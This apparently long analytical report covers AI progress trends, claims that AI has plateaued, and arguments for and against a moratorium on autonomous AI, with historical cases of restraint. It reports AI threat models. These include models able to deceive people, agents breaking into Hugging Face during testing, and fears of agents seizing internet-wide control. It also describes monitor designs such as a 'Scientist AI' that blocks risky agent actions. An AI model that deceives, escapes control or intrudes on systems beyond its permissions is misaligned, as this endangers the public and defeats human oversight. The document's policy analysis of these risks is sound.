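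Research continued through both AI winters. During the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that, in a test, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. AI capabilities can therefore improve while funding stalls, although a long stall will slow research.

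A funding bust now might set AI back more than the AI winters did. Computer chips kept improving during the winters because customers outside AI paid for them. With transistor counts doubling every two years, a researcher whose funding returned after six years could use chips with eight times as many transistors. Today AI developers are among the chip industry's most important customers, so a collapse in AI funding would also reduce the money available for developing better chips.

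### Claims since 2022 that AI has hit a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable or give them real understanding, and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors but still made things up. Marcus's warning about reliability was therefore more accurate than his title's suggestion that progress was stalling.

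The phrase came back in November 2024, when Reuters and The Information reported disappointing results inside the leading companies. The Obsolete Newsletter collected the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. OpenAI employees told The Information that a new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which was expensive and which users did not prefer to its cheaper alternative.

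These reports seem to have been accurate about pretraining at the time. The Obsolete Newsletter distinguished this from a wall for deep learning as a whole, because OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, offered another way to improve. It also noted that Sutskever had a commercial interest in the story, since his new company had much less money than its rivals. The newsletter predicted that investment in AI companies would collapse if deep learning had hit a wall. Investment instead rose steeply, and time horizons grew faster than before.

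Doubts returned after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman had talked up the model, and many users were disappointed. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) suggested that language models might be nearing their limits, citing their energy use, their trouble with complex reasoning and Altman's admission that they had "already saturated the chat use case". Wiblin (2026) reports that the first reasoning models had convinced many people in the field that transformative AI was close, but that in the second half of 2025 forecasts moved back to even later dates than before those models.

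Wiblin recorded that account on 29 January 2026. The next month, METR measured a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 several times as long as GPT-5's. Altman may still have been right about chat, where many users would not notice such gains.

Since 2022, critics have repeatedly identified real weaknesses in the leading method but wrongly expected the whole field to stall. This is a reason to be sceptical when a disappointing release prompts claims that progress is ending. It is weaker evidence that AI has no limit, because the earlier predictions could have failed simply because the limit had not yet been reached. Progress after 2024 also depended on a new way of training models, and nobody can guarantee another one.

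### Technologies that stopped improving on one measure

Some technologies really have stopped improving, at least on the measure people once cared about most.

| Measure | Levelled off | Main causes | What improved instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed of airliners | around 1960 | drag near the speed of sound, fuel costs, noise | fuel efficiency, safety, ticket prices |
| Crewed Moon landings | after December 1972 | cost, loss of political motive | robotic probes, satellites, cheaper launches |
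| New nuclear reactors in the US | orders dried up in the late 1970s | rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand, regulation and opposition | output of existing reactors, other energy sources |
| Clock speed of processors | around 2004 | heat | number of processors per chip, specialised chips |

Faster airliners were physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Its sonic boom also made it unwelcome over land, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Manufacturers worked on efficiency instead, and new jets in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of the late 1960s.

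The Moon landings ended because the US government no longer wanted to pay for them, not because of any physical limit. NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966, when the country was racing the Soviet Union, and only about 1% by 1975, after it had won.

Nuclear power stalled partly because of its cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of electricity from new US plants generally doubled or tripled, and that forecasters underestimated it by a factor of about three for several decades. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock than utilities had expected. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident added to public opposition and led to tighter regulation, so the stall was partly deliberate.

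Processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip performs each second, is the clearest case of a physical limit. Intel's chips went from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold increase. Twenty years later Intel's fastest chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, only about 1.6 times as fast. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

power = *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. When engineers made every dimension of a transistor *k* times smaller, they could also reduce *C* and *V* by a factor of *k* and raise *f* by the same factor. Power per transistor then fell by *k*<sup>2</sup>. So did its area, which meant that a square millimetre of chip produced no more heat than before.

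By about 2004 engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because very small transistors leak too much current at low voltage. With *V* fixed, power per transistor stays the same as *f* rises, but *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors fit in the same area, so each new generation would have produced about twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Software had to do many calculations at once to benefit, and neural networks are very well suited to this.

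Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, continued to hold after clock speeds stopped rising. Someone who measured progress in computing by clock speed would have announced a plateau in 2004, though transistor counts were still growing at nearly the same rate as before. Engineers and journalists had been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades by the time it slowed in the 2010s. Intel said in 2015 that the doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years.

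Physics was a large part of the explanation in only two of the four cases. Costs, demand and politics explained much of the rest, so an engineer who considered only what was technically possible would have missed most of these stalls.

### How long trends usually last

Anecdotes can't show how common such stalls are. Farmer and Lafond tested this with cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year, they measured the average change in cost over the previous five years and extended it into the future. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with what had happened.

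Their model treats progress as a random walk with a steady drift:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + μ + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. A good or bad year has a permanent effect, since the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, a forecast τ years ahead based on *m* years of changes has an expected squared error of

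*K*<sup>2</sup> × (τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/*m*).

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the τ<sup>2</sup>/*m* term from misjudging the underlying rate. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the model described the errors well.

Trends mostly persisted, and they broke too rarely to make forecasting useless. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few of the technologies had enough data to test this.

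Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Their model implied a central estimate of about 27 cents for 2024, but the decline sped up, and Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt by then.

A second forecast in the same paper did much worse. It extended the growth of solar *production* and suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. The same may be true of AI. The price of a given ability is like the cost of solar, while the amount of compute is like solar production in that expanding it takes factories, land and power.

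Another popular rule, Wright's law, holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If it is right, an investment bust would slow improvement by slowing production. A 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart in the data because production usually grows steadily over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

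Predictions of particular inventions have been less reliable. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

### What carries over to AI

Albright's check is more informative than any book of embarrassing predictions because it counts successes as well as failures. Suppose people make 100 predictions that some technology will stall, and 60 come true. A book of bad predictions would include only examples from the other 40, and its readers might conclude that such predictions always fail. Correct predictions of stagnation get little attention. Someone who said in 1965 that airliners would fly no faster in 2025 would not be famous for it. Lists of successful forecasts are selective too.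 Gordon gives five examples, from 1863 to 1949, of writers who foresaw later inventions in detail, but a selection of successes does not show how often such forecasts are right.

Farmer and Lafond's data give a rough base rate for stagnation. In their sample, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. For the fastest ones, a typical shock is about 0.8 times the average yearly gain. With seven years of past data, roughly what exists for AI time horizons, the corrected formula gives a 7% chance of no net progress over the next three years and about a 23% chance that progress falls below half its previous rate.

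These figures are only a starting point. The sample measures costs rather than time horizons, and time horizons have grown faster than any technology in the sample improved. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, which makes trends look more durable than they are. Nuclear power, one of the most tightly regulated technologies in the database, was among the 13, so the base rate is least useful for judging deliberate restraint. Spending on AI cannot keep growing at the present rate for long, which makes a slowdown more likely towards the end of the decade, but AI systems that do research might keep progress going.

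## The case for and against a moratorium on autonomous AI

Deliberate restraint depends largely on whether people find the reasons for it convincing. The most ambitious proposals are for a moratorium, mostly on AI that is both broadly capable and autonomous, because such a system could be dangerous and hard to stop.

### The argument step by step

The proposals differ in detail, but most rely on an argument like this one:

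1. AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
2. No existing method can give good assurance that they won't.
3. Competition prevents any one company or country from waiting until such a method exists.
4. The risk of building these systems now outweighs the benefits that people would lose by waiting.
5. Governments could enforce a joint ban without doing more harm than they prevent.
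6. Governments should therefore ban such systems until developers meet stated conditions.

Supporters of a moratorium spend most of their effort on the first three steps, but the argument also needs the fourth and fifth. A dangerous technology can be worth using if the alternative is worse, as with risky surgery for a serious disease, and a badly designed ban could do more damage than the technology.

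*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives one of the fullest statements of the case for a moratorium. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, points out that developers train AI to reach goals without specifying how, so they cannot reliably predict what it will do. They also understand little of the enormous set of numbers that makes up its neural network. Meanwhile, companies compete for a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage.

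Critics of a moratorium dispute different steps in the argument for it. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also notes that humans are still around three years after an open letter warned of runaway AI. This is weak evidence against the risk, because the models of 2023 were too limited to escape human control.

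In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He does not claim that the methods are ready, which is why he wants to slow down. He also thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but giving up a more powerful model is a much bigger sacrifice than copying a rival's safety test.

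The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these dangers widely known, questions how the risks are weighed against the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) even at a high risk of extinction. Other critics accept the danger but think enforcing a ban would be impossible or oppressive.

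### What each version would ban

Aguirre would ban only the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level. A system with one or two of these properties could remain legal as a tool, such as a program that is highly intelligent but only predicts protein structures, or a general chatbot that has a person directing each step. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to manage them, and wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

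A moratorium on autonomous AI would be hard to enforce because autonomy is easy to add. A developer can turn a capable chatbot into an agent with software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer. If the chatbot is already very general and very intelligent, adding autonomy completes the banned combination, so regulators would have to watch how people use models as well as how developers train them.

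Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued for a narrower ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much control the user gives up, from programs in which the model's output does not affect what happens next to agents that write and run their own code without human limits, and would ban only the last kind. Ordinary agents can already leak private data or act on false information before anyone notices, so their case does not depend on superintelligence and withstands many objections to Aguirre's first step. But a strict reading of the ban might cover some coding agents already on sale, which would then have to be withdrawn.

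In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead of autonomous agents. It would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also check other AI by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. This could preserve many of the scientific benefits of advanced AI, but it would not stop anyone else from building agents, so it complements a ban rather than replacing one.

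The Future of Life Institute organised the best-known public appeals. Its March 2023 letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Replacing a fixed period with conditions makes sense if nobody knows how long the research will take, but the statement did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

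### How positions changed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, agreement on what starts and ends the pause, and someone to settle disputes. One company could pause immediately, but that would mainly change who was in the lead.

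Amodei explained in September why he had come to favour slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying them for safety to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Today's models can do both, so researchers can study them to learn how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

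Two developments made Amodei think the time was needed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer by helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's argument about 2023 could also justify putting off a slowdown every year, since the models of 2028 will probably teach researchers more than those of 2026. He avoids this by arguing that the danger is now close. The right time to slow down therefore depends on when models become similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying but are still weak enough to study safely.

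In November, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. This is in tension with the company's June statement, although one can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now. The November essay also calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would restrict one especially dangerous kind of development and let the rest continue, so Amodei is closer to some supporters of a moratorium than his rejection of a pause suggests.

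Others want to go further. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). He wants chipmakers to stop making chips that can train AI and instead produce chips that can only run approved models. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

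Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models. Developers could keep selling access to existing models and spend the time making them more reliable and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules but said companies had blocked them for years.

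### Whether rivals would gain

If only the leading country stops, it soon loses its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of verified restraint, also finds that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months, but this is not independent support because the model takes the 12-month catch-up time as an input.

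An international moratorium is meant to solve this problem by stopping the rivals too. The objection is that some of them would cheat. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, China, Russia and others would trust one another enough to stop, or that they could force a large state to comply.

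Aguirre replies that AI of this kind would take power from its builders instead of giving it to them. If that is right, it hardly matters who wins, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely the winner is to stay in control.

Much of the disagreement about rivals is a disagreement about the size of the risk of losing control. In an example from the AI Futures Project, that risk is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a stricter safety regime. Suppose that a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control. Racing ahead then turns out well 25% of the time, while caution turns out well about 60% of the time if the rival does not overtake, so caution is the better choice unless the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 58%. If the risk were instead 10% and caution cut it to 4%, caution would be better only if the chance of being overtaken were below about 6%.

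### Whether a pause would store up a jump

If chips and better algorithms accumulated during a pause, the rapid progress afterwards would give people less time to notice problems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, provides a way to estimate the effect. It models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, a developer's compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it.

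Suppose the developer pauses for the first year and then works as it did before. By then it has four times as much compute, so its research starts off twice as fast. By Gan's equations, it gets through the 18 months of progress in about 11 months. The final system arrives only five months late, so the developer has made up more than half of the year it lost.

Gan proposes a different use for the extra compute. During the pause, the developer puts all its compute into safety research. Afterwards, it repeats the original 18-month path at the original speed, which now takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can go to safety research. In Gan's example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

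That result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements that a month of research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later risk. The 8% outcome assumes that research is at least 69% as productive as this estimate. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy in the model could keep the risk under about 5% a month without falling more than a year behind schedule.

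An overhang is therefore dangerous mainly if developers use the accumulated compute to move faster, as competition would encourage them to do. A moratorium that simply expired would leave them free to do this, so a limit on the pace of development would need to follow it. Krueger's plan would also reduce the problem, by stopping the supply of new training chips. Neither measure would stop people from thinking of better algorithms.

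### How long it is worth waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would deny many of these people a much longer life. Bostrom uses a model to weigh these deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone.

The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so a constant fraction *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 die each year. After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

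Waiting is more attractive if safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, so that the risk after *t* years is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile until the gain in safety no longer makes up for the deaths in the meantime. That happens when the risk reaches

*p*<sub>launch</sub> = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

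and the best delay is the time it takes to get there:

delay = ln(*p*<sub>0</sub> / *p*<sub>launch</sub>) / *r*.

If the risk is already below *p*<sub>launch</sub>, launching at once is optimal in the model. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and *p*<sub>launch</sub> is 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The delays in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

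| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | none | none | 97% |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Greater risk always justifies a longer wait. The longest waits are justified when safety research makes moderate progress, because waiting only adds deaths if the research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two fits the lower rows of the table, where safety research cuts the risk by at least half each year.

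Reasonable changes to the assumptions move the best delay by a few years. At 50% risk and 10% progress, valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Also allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives raises it to 8.4 years.

### Whose lives count

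The model averages over everyone alive, but people differ greatly in how long they can wait. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Putting other values into the same formula shows how large the differences are. Every row assumes a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Whose interests count, and what AI offers | Best delay |
|---|---|
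| Everyone alive, in Bostrom's basic case | 9.4 years |
| Only people with 10 years left to live | 4 months |
| Only people with 70 years left to live | 14 years |
| Everyone alive, if safer tools first double remaining life expectancy to 80 years | 15 years |
| Everyone alive, if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 20 years |
| Humanity's long-term survival, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 38 years |

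The last row needs a different calculation, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. If superintelligence would remove all other extinction risks, the only drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Replacing the death rate with a yearly extinction risk *b* gives *p*<sub>launch</sub> = *b*/(*b* + *r*), which is about 0.9% here. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when AI is dangerous compared with everything else. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

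In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets future generations aside and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics think it will encourage haste anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent". In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that existing people's interests are one part of a plausible ethical view, and that it helps to study the parts separately.

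Another problem is that the calculation counts only expected years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. The launch-or-never rule would allow killing nearly everyone so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to treat the 97% figure as a product of the calculation's assumptions and not as an acceptable risk.

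### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep using it as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, that means continuing until

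*v* = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

In the United States *v*, the value of a year of life divided by average consumption, is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, and when they should stop depends on how fast it rises. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, a common assumption, *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that *v* grows roughly in line with consumption, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, they should not start under either assumption.

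Jones then considers a single gamble that could also make people live longer. Under the more cautious assumption, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth alone. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because consuming more eventually does little to improve life. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Longer lives and extinction risk both concern survival, so the benefit of longer lives does not shrink as people get richer.

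Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption but no medical gains, lower discounting reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1%. With a halved death rate, lower discounting raises it from 30% to 91%, because the many people born in the future would also live longer.

Jones does not model how delay makes AI safer, but the limits imply a minimum wait. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, it takes 22 years to reach 4.9% and five to reach 29%. The case against delay therefore depends heavily on whether AI would extend lives, and on whether extending them requires the kind of AI that a moratorium would ban.

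Aguirre thinks controllable tools could transform medicine and science without autonomous AI. Hendrycks adds that leading developers other than Google have few people working on healthcare, because most of their revenue comes from coding. If tools can deliver most of the medical benefits, people would lose much less under a moratorium, and by extending lives, the tools would make it easier to wait for autonomous AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but nobody knows how much of that progress needs autonomous systems.

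### When to stop, and for how long

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to test. In a more detailed version of the model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after that point, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best policy in this version is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

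This is a serious challenge to a moratorium on development, which would keep researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand. But the challenge holds only if a company can build such a system and contain it while studying it. That looks doubtful, because the July break-ins happened during testing, before any release. A pause before release would come too late to prevent any danger that begins in the laboratory.

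Bostrom's model also supports tying launch to conditions rather than a fixed date. He adds imperfect safety tests, which dangerous systems usually fail and safe ones usually pass, and lets the results determine when to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the risk rises slightly, from 15% to 17%. People are better off in both cases because they wait longer when the test results give them a reason to.

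### Lasting bans and concentrated power

A ban with no end date might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people who decide may always be fairly young and healthy, and so have a personal interest in waiting. When the planned date came, a new generation of officials could have its own reasons for delay. A tight global ban would be the hardest to lift, because no country would be free to show that development was safe.

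Enforcement could also concentrate power. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel with Hendrycks that stopping AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The Internet Governance Project expects a working ban to involve systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. An exemption for national security would create another danger by leaving the most powerful AI with the military, under less public oversight.

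Supporters can answer that the largest training runs need huge data centres and specialised chips, which governments can monitor without watching ordinary computer users. This answer is good at first but gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they continued to make compute 3.5 times as effective each year, as the figures from Whitfill and colleagues imply, a run that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers or restrict research on algorithms as well. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against one lasting a year or two.

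Unrestrained development could concentrate power too. Aguirre expects a handful of companies running superhuman AI to absorb much of the economy and perhaps take over governments, or be taken over by them. Any concentration of power under a moratorium thus has to be compared with the concentration that might happen without one.

Someone would also have to judge whether developers had met the conditions for lifting the ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry should not make that judgement. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it did not stop Anthropic from preparing to go public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Karpf replies that this works in banking because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.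 Without such backing, he argues, evaluators who earned a fraction of their neighbours' salaries would eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

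## Technologies that were deliberately held back

The case for a moratorium on AI depends on people being able to make one last. Scientists, governments and companies have held back valuable technologies before, for periods ranging from a few months to decades.

### How researchers collected the cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, that restraint is more common than people think. His examples include weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, and he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but says many still need much more analysis.

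In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) listed technologies that seemed to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. She presents their economic value as a guess. Her research group, AI Impacts, later adopted a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*: someone must have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. By October 2023 it had investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

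All these lists were compiled by looking for cases of restraint, so they can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas argues that there is also an opposite bias, because people remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones that nobody built. The causes are often unclear too. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. Individual cases are more useful for showing how restraint works than for estimating how likely it is.

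### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later, other researchers used similar methods to put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

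In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was potential and that there was little experimental evidence for it.

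Many scientists protested the halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Some experiments required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money.

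Commercial interests soon strained the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) also describes a breach in early 1977 by a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene. The team used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results after discovering the mistake. Outsiders learned of the breach through rumours. Genentech, a new company, legally avoided the rules by building its genes from chemicals instead of copying them from natural DNA.

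Experience showed that the dangers were small, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, partly under pressure from European scientists, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. The moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause to write safety rules but not for a long ban, because scientists stopped only two kinds of experiment and expected to restart soon.

### Human cloning and edited babies

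After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Most also forbid heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations inherit. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though they never explicitly agreed to avoid it and it might have made them more competitive.

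The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the ban on editing by altering embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that from March 2017 He recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers and had other people take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, according to *Making sense of it all*. The deception went undiscovered for 20 months, until He announced the birth of twins in November 2018. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, and China later tightened its criminal law. No one is publicly known to have repeated the experiment, so the punishment and worldwide condemnation may have deterred others.

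Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease also have a good substitute for embryo editing, since a clinic can usually test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would be almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo.

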